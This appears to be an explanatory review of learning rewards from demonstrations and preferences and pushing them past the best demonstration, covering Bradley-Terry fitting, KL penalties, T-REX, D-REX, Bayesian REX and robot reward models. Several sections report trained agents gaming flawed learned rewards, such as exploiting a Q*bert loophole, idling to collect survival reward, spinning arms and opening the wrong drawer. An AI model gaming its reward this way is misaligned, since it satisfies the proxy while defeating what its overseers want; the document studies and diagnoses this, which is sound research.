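# Extrapolating learned rewards beyond the best human demonstration: hazards, diagnostics and limits

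## What does it mean to push a learned reward past the best demonstration?

A learned reward is a model that scores behaviour. Developers fit it to examples that people have produced, ranked or compared, and use it where they cannot measure what they want (the true reward), such as whether an answer is helpful or a robot walks well. They then train an AI system to earn a high score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the language-model version, RLHF, as a crucial tool for building the latest systems. Engineers who design proteins and materials do much the same when they fit a score to a fixed dataset of past designs and search for a design that scores higher. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this practice.

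In both settings the aim is usually to do better than anything in the data. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, distinguish two standards. A policy (the system being trained, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible action or response) can beat the demonstrations on average, or it can beat the best demonstration, the single example with the highest true reward. The second is harder, and because the data contain no example of success at that level, any score the learned reward gives there is a prediction.

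### Why not just copy the demonstrators?

Copying is safer, but a perfect imitator cannot outperform the best expert it copies. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Suppose several experts answer the same questions and a model gives each answer exactly as often as the group does. The model's average reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's reward.

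The ceiling is only rough, though. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on online chess games between players rated 1000 or below, and it played at about 1500. They sampled at very low temperature, so the model almost always played the move it rated most probable. This works like a majority vote, which removes individual blunders because players rarely all make the same one. A second model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, which Zhang and colleagues connect to less diverse data. Voting can remove only the mistakes that the demonstrators do not share.

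A system might do better by inferring what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. But Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that the usual methods look for a reward under which the demonstrator is near-optimal. If the demonstrator was clumsy, the inferred reward favours clumsiness. They propose ranking the demonstrations and fitting a reward that explains the ranking. If the better demonstrations have more of some feature than the worse ones, an even better attempt may have more still, and a system can pursue that feature further than any demonstrator did.

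Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The main reason to risk going beyond the best demonstration is that people can recognise better work than they can produce, and a learned reward makes it possible to train a model on those judgements.

### From comparisons to a score

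The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers behaviour A to behaviour B:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

- P(A ≻ B) is the probability that the person picks A over B.
- r(A) is the score that the learned reward gives to A.
- r(B) is the score that it gives to B.
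- exp(·) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets, which keeps every term positive.

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

To fit the reward, a computer adjusts the unknown scores until the formula makes people's known choices as probable as possible. The reward has to be a function of the behaviour's features, because otherwise it could score only the examples it was fitted on. For language, as Liu and colleagues describe, developers usually take an existing language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. For a game or a robot, Brown and colleagues use a neural network to score each moment and add up the scores over the whole attempt.

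The formula uses only differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so comparisons can show how good a behaviour is relative to others, but not in absolute terms. They also don't directly constrain the score of any behaviour that wasn't compared. The model's functional form determines how scores extend to those behaviours.

### Optimising the score, and measuring how hard

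The simplest way to use a learned reward is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the starting policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. It doesn't train the policy, so it can only pick from responses the starting policy already produces, however rarely.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself by scoring its behaviours with the learned reward and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, so that training maximises the average score minus τ times the KL divergence from the starting policy, where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

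Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. For each response drawn from the trained policy, we divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under the starting policy and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of these logarithms over many draws, in units called nats. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If training restricts the policy to a set of responses that together made up 1% of the starting policy's output, without changing their relative frequencies, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

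The penalised problem has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/τ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If one response scores 3 higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 20 when τ is 1 and about 400 when τ is 0.5. Weakening the penalty therefore quickly concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses, whether or not those scores are correct.

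Researchers long gave the divergence for best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close when each individual response is very improbable, as with long texts, and n is not too large. It grows slowly with n. According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reaching 10 nats by best-of-n would take an n of around 60,000, which is why heavier optimisation normally uses reinforcement learning.

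KL divergence measures how far a policy is from the starting policy, not how far it is from the data used to learn the reward, and one distance can be small while the other is large.

### A line that helps and then harms

Suppose x is the amount of detail in an answer and the true reward is 14x − x², so more detail raises the reward up to x = 7 and lowers it after that. The demonstrators wrote five answers, at x = 1 to 5, with true rewards of 13, 24, 33, 40 and 45. Someone who sees only these five points and fits a straight line by least squares, which minimizes the sum of squared errors, gets 7 + 8x.

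| x | In the data? | True reward | Line's prediction | Prediction minus truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 13 | 15 | 2 |
| 2 | yes | 24 | 23 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | 33 | 31 | −2 |
| 4 | yes | 40 | 39 | −1 |
| 5 | yes | 45 | 47 | 2 |
| 6 | no | 48 | 55 | 7 |
| 7 | no | 49 | 63 | 14 |
| 8 | no | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| 9 | no | 45 | 79 | 34 |
| 10 | no | 40 | 87 | 47 |

The line is an excellent fit by the usual checks. It accounts for about 98% of the variation in reward (R² ≈ 0.98), is never off by more than 2, and ranks all ten pairs of demonstrations correctly.

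Suppose we now optimise the line. At x = 7 it predicts 63, and the true reward is 49, which is still better than the best demonstration. At x = 10 it predicts 87, but the true reward is 40, which is worse than the best demonstration. The line's slope is 8 everywhere, so a procedure that climbs it step by step never reaches a stopping point, while the true gains from each step after x = 5 are 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5. Climbing the line therefore improves the true reward up to x = 7, even though the predictions are already too high, and reduces it after that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of this over-optimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

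Best-of-n follows the same pattern. Suppose the starting policy produces each whole number from 1 to 10 equally often, so that a single draw has an average true reward of 38.5. Taking the draw that scores highest on the line, best-of-3 averages about 44.3, well above the average demonstration (31) and just below the best one (45). With more draws, the average falls back towards 40, because x = 10 is selected whenever it is drawn. A policy that always produces 10 has a divergence of only log 10, or 2.3 nats, from the starting policy, yet it is five units beyond the nearest demonstration.

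More comparisons among the same five answers would not have helped, because the line and the true curve rank those answers identically. They rank 7 and 10 differently, but nobody compared that pair. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) proves tighter guarantees for models trained to rank designs than for models trained to predict their values. Ranking may well be the better target, but here the line ranks the data perfectly and still fails beyond it. The same paper identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error, which fits this example, where the data stop at 5 and the optimum is at 7.

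A parabola would have recovered the truth exactly, but the person fitting the line has an R² of 0.98 and no particular reason to try one. Using a flexible model does not solve the problem in general either. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, review proofs that some families of functions are easy to learn on average and easy to optimise when known, yet impossible to optimise well from any manageable number of samples. In one such family, whose values lie between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee coming appreciably closer than 1/2 to the optimum. Almost every point can be learned well, but the few that cannot are the ones that matter for optimisation. Qian and colleagues conclude that a model needs to be accurate only along the path the optimiser takes.

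### Three things called extrapolation

People describe all of this as extrapolation, and the word covers at least three different things.

The first is a score above any in the data, which concerns the output, or how good the behaviour is. The other two concern the input. Range extrapolation is prediction where some variable lies outside the values seen, as at x = 7 or x = 10. Combination extrapolation is prediction where every variable is within the range seen but the combination is new. For example, if every detailed answer in the data was cautious in tone and every brief one was confident, an answer that is both detailed and confident is new, even though the data include many detailed answers and many confident ones. The distinction between range and combination extrapolation comes from ecology, where models predict which places suit a species. Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) observe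 in *Here be dragons* that most methods for spotting extrapolation check each variable separately and so miss new combinations.

A higher score need not involve either kind of new input. If the true reward is still 14x − x² but the demonstrations are at x = 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12, the best demonstration earns 40. The answer at x = 7 earns 49, is well inside the range, and cannot be a new combination because there is only one variable. A parabola fitted to these six points finds it. A straight line cannot, whatever the data, because a sloping line is highest at one end of any range, so the optimiser always goes to the edge or past it. A new input also need not score higher, since x = 0 is outside the original range and earns nothing.

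Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show the same separation in trained models. They trained a small language model on text about a fictional world, written by simulated experts who each made their own errors. With 100 experts who each knew only a fifth of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. It far outscored every expert without any new input, because all the questions concerned the kind of material the experts had covered. In another test, the questions required combining a fact that only one expert knew with a fact that only another knew. That is much closer to combination extrapolation, and it depends on the model having learned a structure that connects the two facts.

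The boundary between interpolation and extrapolation is less clear for real reward models. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) counts a point as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the data, the smallest shape without dents that contains every data point. With more than about 100 variables, it argues, new points almost never do, for any realistic amount of data. The language models that Liu and colleagues list represent a prompt and response with between 768 and 12,288 numbers. Nearly every new response is therefore extrapolation by the hull test, even an ordinary one, so the test reveals little about risk. Regression theory has graded measures, such as leverage, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of the data, and prediction intervals, which widen with that distance. But distance alone can't show whether the reward is wrong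 at a point, since x = 7 and x = 10 both lie outside the data in the first version of the example and only one of them is a mistake.

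## When has a learned reward produced better behaviour than its demonstrators?

The clearest tests come from video games and simulated robots, where an experimenter knows the true reward and can hide it during training. In 2019, Brown and colleagues used this setting to test T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which fits a reward to ranked demonstrations. Few later experiments test so directly whether a learned reward correctly scores behaviour better than any it was fitted on.

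### How T-REX works

For each of eight Atari games, Brown and colleagues took recordings of twelve complete games and ranked them from worst to best by true score. Twelve recordings give only 66 pairs, which is very little for a neural network that has to read a screen. They therefore drew pairs of recordings, cut a snippet of 50 to 100 observations from each, and labelled the snippet from the better game as the better snippet. This gave 6,000 training pairs per game. (Enduro, a racing game, needed whole games with frames left out.)

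Some of these labels are wrong, because a poor game can contain a good stretch. To reduce the problem, they never let the snippet from the better game start earlier than the one from the worse game. This improved the results and also encourages a reward that rises as a game goes on. That is an extra assumption about good play that happens to suit many Atari games.

Each observation is a stack of four frames with the game score and the number of lives blanked out. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the network's total scores for the two snippets into a probability for each label, and the training loss is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. The loss is about 0.05 when the correct snippet leads by 3 and about 3.05 when it trails by 3, so training mostly corrects confident mistakes.

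The reward then stays fixed while PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, uses it to train a new player for 50 million frames, with no further human input and no access to the real score.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true rankings | T-REX, crowd rankings | Predicted return tracks true return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 3,457.2 | yes |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 253.2 | yes |
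| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 0.03 | yes |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | weakly |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | −13.0 | weakly |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,345.8 | 66,082 | weakly |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 655.3 | yes |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,005.3 | yes |

With true rankings of the demonstrations, T-REX's policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. The exception was Hero, where the policy scored zero and the best demonstration scored 13,235. A cloning method given the same recordings scored below the average demonstration in every game.

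The T-REX figures are averages over 30 games for the best of three training runs. Picking the best run requires the true score, so a developer without it could easily have ended up with a worse policy.

### Was the reward right, or just lucky?

A high final score does not show that the learned reward extrapolates well, so Brown and colleagues also drew extrapolation plots. They collected recordings of play much better than any demonstration and plotted each one's total learned reward against its true score. If the reward extrapolates well, it keeps rising with the true score past the best demonstration. An experimenter can make such a plot for a game, but a developer usually has no examples that surpass the best demonstration and have known true rewards.

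The plots looked good for Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Seaquest and Space Invaders. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward had every alien destroyed and the player's barriers intact, although no demonstration had ever cleared the aliens. This is a very clear example of successful extrapolation, because the learned reward rose as the number of aliens fell, and that trend held down to zero aliens.

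The other three games had weak correlations. In Pong the reward overfitted to the demonstrations and gave higher totals to longer games, so the policy dragged out rallies without winning or losing by much. Its score of −2 beats the best demonstration but is still a loss. In Hero, a maze game with several objectives, the policy failed completely. In Q\*bert the policy found a repeatable way to score that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board. Q\*bert's gain was the largest in the table, but its reward did not track the true score well, so the gain should not count as evidence of accurate extrapolation.

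Results were similarly mixed for simulated robots that had to move forward as far as possible. On the two-legged HalfCheetah, the T-REX policy trained on the weakest set of demonstrations covered a distance of 46.9, compared with 12.5 for the best demonstration in that set and 199.1 for PPO trained on the true reward. The demonstrators in that set crawled, and the policy learned to crawl faster but not to run upright. On the four-legged Ant, the policy trained on the better of two sets of demonstrations covered only 7.3, compared with 54.6 for the best demonstration.

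### How good were the demonstrators?

Brown and colleagues mostly used partly trained agents as demonstrators, rather than people. They made the demonstrations with copies of a PPO player saved early in its training on the true score, so the demonstrators still had a great deal of room for improvement.

The T-REX paper's appendix compares its results with those of Ibarz and colleagues, who had earlier trained Atari players with a different method and far stronger demonstrations. The T-REX policy outscored the best of those stronger demonstrations in only one of the seven games common to both studies, Breakout. In Seaquest it scored 747, while the best demonstration scored 101,120. Ibarz and colleagues' own method beat its best demonstration in only three of nine games, despite using 3,400 comparisons collected during training. The methods differ, so this is not a controlled test of demonstrator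 quality, but it suggests that poor demonstrations are much easier to surpass than good ones.

T-REX also learned from recordings of human novices in five games, with the recordings ranked by true score. It outscored the best human recording in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). It fell short in Ms Pacman (551 against 1,360) and Montezuma's Revenge (0 against 2,600). Both are maze games that require balancing several objectives, as Hero does.

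For the crowd rankings in the table, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk watched pairs of the original machine recordings and chose the better player. The majority choice matched the true ranking 58.6% to 88.1% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. Enduro had the least accurate labels, close to chance, and its policy scored almost nothing. None of these experiments compared a learned reward with people playing as well as they could.

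### Rankings made from noise

Later in 2019, Brown and colleagues removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then degrades the copy by replacing some of its actions with random ones. It ranks games with 2% random actions above games with 25%, and so on down to fully random play. T-REX takes these rankings as input, in the hope that whatever improves as the noise falls will keep improving past the demonstrator's level.

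D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. It scored 94.7 in Breakout, against 59 for the best demonstration, and 7,220 in Beam Rider, against 2,216. It fell short only in Pong, where it scored −9.5 against 14. In Q\*bert, the policy used what the researchers describe as a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points.

A sigmoid function squashes the learned reward to between 0 and 1 before PPO uses it, so every extra moment of play adds reward. To find out whether that alone explained the gains, they also trained players on a constant reward of +1 per step. These players beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, although their reward carried no information about the demonstrator's aims beyond staying alive. D-REX scored higher than the constant reward in every game except Pong. In Enduro and Seaquest, where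 a player can last indefinitely by doing nothing, players trained on the constant reward scored 0 and 1 respectively. So the learned reward did contribute, but beating the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout or Q\*bert is weak evidence that it captured what the demonstrator wanted.

The experimenters also had to supply some knowledge of their own. Some policies stayed on the start screen and collected small rewards almost forever, so the experimenters added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last.

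### When must extrapolation succeed?

The same work contains a theorem that gives a sufficient condition for a trained policy to beat its demonstrators:

J(optimal) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

- J is the average true return, meaning the total true reward of an attempt when each step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1.
- The left side is the demonstrators' shortfall, or how far their average return lies below that of the optimal policy.
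- ε_Φ is the feature-matching error. The learned reward is a weighted sum of features, with absolute weights adding up to at most 1. For each feature, compare its discounted total under the optimal policy with its total under the trained policy. ε_Φ is the largest of these differences.
- ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error that the learned reward makes in any single state.

The proof bounds how far the trained policy can fall below the optimal one. Under the learned reward, their returns differ by at most ε_Φ, because the weights are small. The true reward differs from the learned one by at most ‖ε‖∞ at each step, which adds up to at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) over an attempt. In the worst case, the learned reward overestimates the trained policy's return and underestimates the optimal policy's, each by this full amount, so the error counts twice. If the demonstrators fall short of the optimum by more than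 ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ), the trained policy must outperform them.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the worst error is 0.01 per step. The last term is then 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99), or 2 units of return. This is modest if the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, because the highest possible return is then 100. With a worst error of 0.1, the term would be 20.

Suppose the optimal policy earns 90, the demonstrations average 60, and the best demonstration earns 85. With a feature-matching error of 4, the trained policy is at most 6 below the optimum, so it earns at least 84. That is well above the average demonstration but may be below the best. The theorem as stated covers only the average. The same argument would cover the best demonstration if its shortfall from the optimum, here 5, were larger than the bound of 6. The guarantee is therefore easiest to obtain when the demonstrators perform poorly, and it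 disappears as they approach the optimum.

Nobody can check the guarantee in practice, also because of how its error terms are defined. The worst error is taken over all states, including those no demonstrator reached, and the data don't limit it there, as with the straight line in the earlier example. The feature-matching error is no easier to measure, since it requires knowing what the optimal policy does. I think the theorem is more useful for explaining the Atari results than for predicting new ones.

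Brown and colleagues also worked out why rankings help. If the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, each comparison rules out every set of weights that would reverse it. Under simplifying assumptions, a random comparison removes about half of the remaining wrong candidates, so seven comparisons remove 99% of them. But the comparisons must be sampled at random from all possible attempts, including excellent ones, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge is infeasible. Comparisons among weak demonstrations leave open how to rank better attempts, which a learner needs to know to go beyond those demonstrations.

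### Keeping many rewards instead of one

Many different rewards fit the same rankings, so one option is to keep a large sample of those rewards. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) did this in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, with a method called Bayesian REX. They trained a network to summarise the screen in 64 features, froze it, and drew 200,000 sets of weights on those features. Sets that made the known rankings more probable came up more often. Predicting any policy's return under every sampled reward then takes little computation. The average of these returns is a best guess, and the 5th percentile is a cautious lower bound.

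A policy trained on the average reward beat the best demonstration in all five games tested, scoring 390.7 in Breakout against the demonstration's 32. The lower bound was a more novel contribution, and it worked well in Beam Rider. Both measures correctly ranked four partly trained players, two of which outscored every demonstration. A fifth player that did nothing had the highest average prediction, 102.5 against 57.6 for the best real player, because it survived until the emulator timed out. This is a small instance of reward misidentification, in which a reward ranks ordinary behaviour correctly but gives its top score to something useless. The do-nothing player's lower bound was −1,557, which made the error clear.

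In Breakout, the lower bound ranked the policies in the wrong order. The policy trained on the single most probable reward was excellent, but its bound was far worse than that of a player who never released the ball.

| Breakout policy | True score | Average prediction | Lower bound | Average after two more rankings | Lower bound after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best partly trained player | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
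| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Brown and colleagues say the bound was probably low because no demonstration had reached the upper layers of bricks, so the rankings could not rule out that only the lower layers should be hit. The bound penalised unfamiliar behaviour, including excellent play, and anyone who trusted it would have rejected the best policy available. They then ranked one game by the excellent policy above all the demonstrations and one do-nothing game below them. This corrected the estimates, which the 66 comparisons among the original demonstrations could not do. This correction requires a judge who can recognise the new behaviour as better, which is easy in Breakout.

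### Robots since 2025

Recent work has moved to physical robots. People usually demonstrate a task by controlling the robot remotely, and the controls often limit even skilled demonstrators. In *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) studied people using a joystick that moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time. The demonstrators knew what to do and reached the goal, but slowly and in segments.

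The method learns how close each state is to the goal. A state k steps before the end of a demonstration gets the value δ^k, where δ is between 0 and 1, and the robot receives a reward whenever its estimated closeness increases. The reward doesn't depend on actions, so the robot can move in ways the joystick did not allow. Earlier versions of this approach gave a value of zero to unfamiliar states the robot visited, which discouraged short cuts.

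Li and colleagues instead estimate where the values are reliable. They run the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much its outputs vary. A new state counts as reliable if the outputs vary no more than they do on the demonstrated states. When the robot's path leaves reliable states and later returns to them, the states in between get values interpolated from the two ends. A short cut through unreliable states therefore gets credit only if it leads back to reliable ones. This is much more cautious than extending a trend past its last data point.

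On a real robot arm, the resulting policy finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, while a cloned policy, which moved much like the demonstrators, took 100 seconds. In a simulated maze, the method succeeded every time while using only actions outside the demonstrator's limits. A rival method that infers rewards from noise levels, similar to D-REX, failed to learn a pushing task from similarly constrained demonstrations. The D-REX theorem does allow for this kind of success, because it depends on states and lets the learner have different actions from the demonstrator. The main restriction is that the task must have a clear goal state, as putting an object in a given place does and writing a good essay does not.

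Other groups use vision-language models, which take in images and text together, to judge from video whether a robot has succeeded. These learned rewards can improve a policy, but the experiments mostly compare it with an imitation-trained policy or one trained on a human-given reward, and much less often with the demonstrators. *RoboReward* (2026) trained a real arm on two tasks. With a person judging success, the arm succeeded 90% of the time at opening a drawer and 75% of the time at the other task. The learned reward closed much of the gap to human judging but fell short on both tasks, reaching 80% on the drawer. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a reward tuned on demonstrations performed on par with a hand-defined success test for putting a lid on a pot. The untuned version often classified failures as successes and produced a substantially weaker policy.

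Errors of this kind can make a robot perform worse than before. *Large Reward Models* (2026) used progress scores from a general-purpose model to select which of a robot's own attempts it should imitate. Success rates rose on two tasks and fell by 11.6 and 28.4 percentage points on two others. A model specialised for robot progress improved success more consistently, though the general-purpose model achieved the best result on one task.

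Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, also replaced the physical world with a learned video simulator. Their policies practised in the simulator, and a vision-language model judged the simulated footage by majority vote over five viewings. Success on real robots rose by 24–30% over imitation-trained policies. The comparison again leaves out the demonstrators, so it is hard to tell whether the policies surpassed them. *ROVE* (2026) suggests there is room to do so. It finds that remote-controlled demonstrations on humanoid robots can be suboptimal, and that a policy guided by learned estimates of how well an attempt is going does better than one that copies every demonstration equally.

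The strongest recent results against skilled human operators use a simpler reward. *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials across eight real-robot tasks, including folding boxes and juicing oranges, with completion times that match or beat expert operators. For nearly all of these tasks, the robot earned a reward when a person pressed a key to mark success, with small penalties for taking longer and for jerky movement. In *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a person also labelled each attempt as a success or failure, and training kept the policy close to the imitation policy it started from. The robots performed the hardest part of precise tasks such as inserting an Ethernet plug up to three times faster than before, and on some tasks they were faster than people controlling them remotely.

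In both cases the robot exceeded its demonstrators without the reward having to extrapolate very far. A person can see whether a plug is in its socket no matter how quickly the robot put it there, and a clock can measure how long that took.

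## Why does a reward that fits the data fail when it is optimised?

Most tasks lack a success test as clear as checking whether a plug is in its socket, so developers usually judge a learned reward by how often it correctly predicts comparisons held out of its training data. A reward can do this almost perfectly and still produce useless behaviour once a policy is trained on it. This failure is called reward misidentification. The reward may rely on a feature that matches the true reward only in the data, or optimisation may select behaviour that the reward overestimates. The true reward may also level off or reverse beyond the data, or a few of the learned reward's errors may be enormous.

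### A feature that matched only in the data

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward misidentification in three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. Each task had a known true reward. They mixed random actions into an expert policy's behaviour to get attempts of varying quality, used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair, and fitted a small neural network to 52,326 of these comparisons. The test set had another 1,770 comparisons among 60 separate attempts.

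They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with the same number of training steps.

| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward | Learned reward's total for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 and 124.0 |
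| Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The last column rules out a failure of reinforcement learning. If the algorithm had failed to find good behaviour, the policy trained on the true reward would have scored higher on the learned reward too. In all three tasks it scored lower, so the algorithm did find behaviour that scored highly on the learned reward, but that behaviour was bad.

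The feeding robot shows how this can happen. In most of the data the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth (positive in front of the mouth, negative behind it) instead of a smaller distance. When the spoon is 10 cm in front, both rewards are −10. When it is 10 cm behind, the distance reward is still −10, but the signed-difference reward is +10. So the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. It still succeeded 60% of the time, but its average true return was −27.4, compared with 128.9 for the policy trained on the true reward.

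In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. The learned reward correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target. But joint speed was weakly correlated with reward in the data, so the network put a small positive weight on it. A weight of, say, 0.01 adds only 0.05 at a speed of 5, which hardly affects test accuracy, but it adds 5 at a speed of 500. A tiny error in a weight can therefore determine the result of optimisation if the feature it multiplies can grow almost without limit.

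Removing features that did not affect the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model misused a feature that the true reward does depend on. Hiding a relevant feature, the food, from the reward model also did harm. The robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled its contents, and succeeded 4% of the time. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99% of the time.

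Higher test accuracy did not reliably mean a better policy. Some rewards fitted to noisy preferences matched or exceeded the accuracy of a reward fitted to perfect ones, yet produced far worse behaviour. In one comparison, the reward that produced worse behaviour had a validation accuracy of 0.995, while the other had 0.985. Tien and colleagues also found that, on the data used for fitting, the rewards learned from noisy preferences were closer to the true reward than those learned from perfect preferences, but they were further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

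*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) gives a simpler demonstration. An agent walks across a grid to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In attempts where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success. A reward that relies on still water fits these attempts, but an agent can earn it by stopping anywhere. On the version with lava in the way, standard preference learning had an average return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five runs. Chen and colleagues attribute this spread to how often a run learned the wrong feature. When two features fit the data about equally well, chance can decide which one the network uses.

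### When success and failure rise together

In those experiments, anyone who watched the trained policy could see that something was wrong. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case that is harder to notice. They told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and trained it on scores from Robometer, a reward model that reads an instruction and frames of video. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate of failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which is within the margin of error. A second reward model, RoboReward-8B, had the same effect as Robometer.

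A developer who checked Robometer's overall accuracy beforehand would have missed its weakness on wrong-drawer failures. It scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was still high because wrong-drawer attempts made up only about a sixth of the failures, and most of the others scored very low.

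The exact solution for penalised training explains why both outcomes grew. It reweights each attempt by exp(score/τ), where τ is the penalty strength. When τ is high, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts. Before training, successes averaged 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. If every attempt scored exactly its group's average and τ were 0.5, successes would grow from 17% to about 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to about 23%. Both would replace low-scoring failures, even though Robometer scores successes slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures. With a weaker penalty, the highest scores matter most. If wrong-drawer attempts have those scores, the success rate falls, as it did in two runs with a more restricted kind of training.

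Luo and colleagues used this rule to make predictions before training on a second task, stacking a red cube on a block with a decoy cube nearby. They predicted that training on Robometer would increase wrong-cube stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two. The drawer result also held on a real arm. Three policies trained on Robometer in simulation opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the policy they started from.

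Robometer could recognise drawer-opening but not which drawer the instruction meant. To test this explanation, the researchers moved every object the instruction did not name back to its starting position, rendered the video again, and scored the new video instead. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The starting policy was already opening wrong drawers, so optimisation could make this mistake more common without discovering any new behaviour.

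### Selecting the overestimates

A learned reward can use all the right features and still disappoint. Suppose that each response's score is its true reward plus an error that has nothing to do with the response's quality. High errors are as common as low ones, so the scores are right on average. The top scores are not, because a response usually reaches the top by being good and also having a favourable error. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the size of this effect:

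E[X | X + Z = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

- X is the true reward and Z is the error. They are independent and both have normal distributions.
- s is the learned reward's score.
- E[·] is an average and Var(·) a variance.
- The left side is the average true reward among responses that score s.

The fraction of a predicted gain that is real is the slope of a regression of true reward on score. This slope equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If those differences and the scoring errors have equal variance, half of any predicted gain is real.

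Suppose a response's score is its true reward plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If we keep the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its score averages about 3.5 and its true reward about 1.8. Selecting by true reward would give an average of about 2.5. If the error variance is 3 instead, the average top score rises to about 5.0, while the true reward of the selected response falls to about 1.25.

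This cause alone never makes the true reward fall. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so a higher score always goes with a higher average true reward, however hard we select. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the true reward and saw that reward fall. They concluded that the noise had some other distribution or that another effect was involved.

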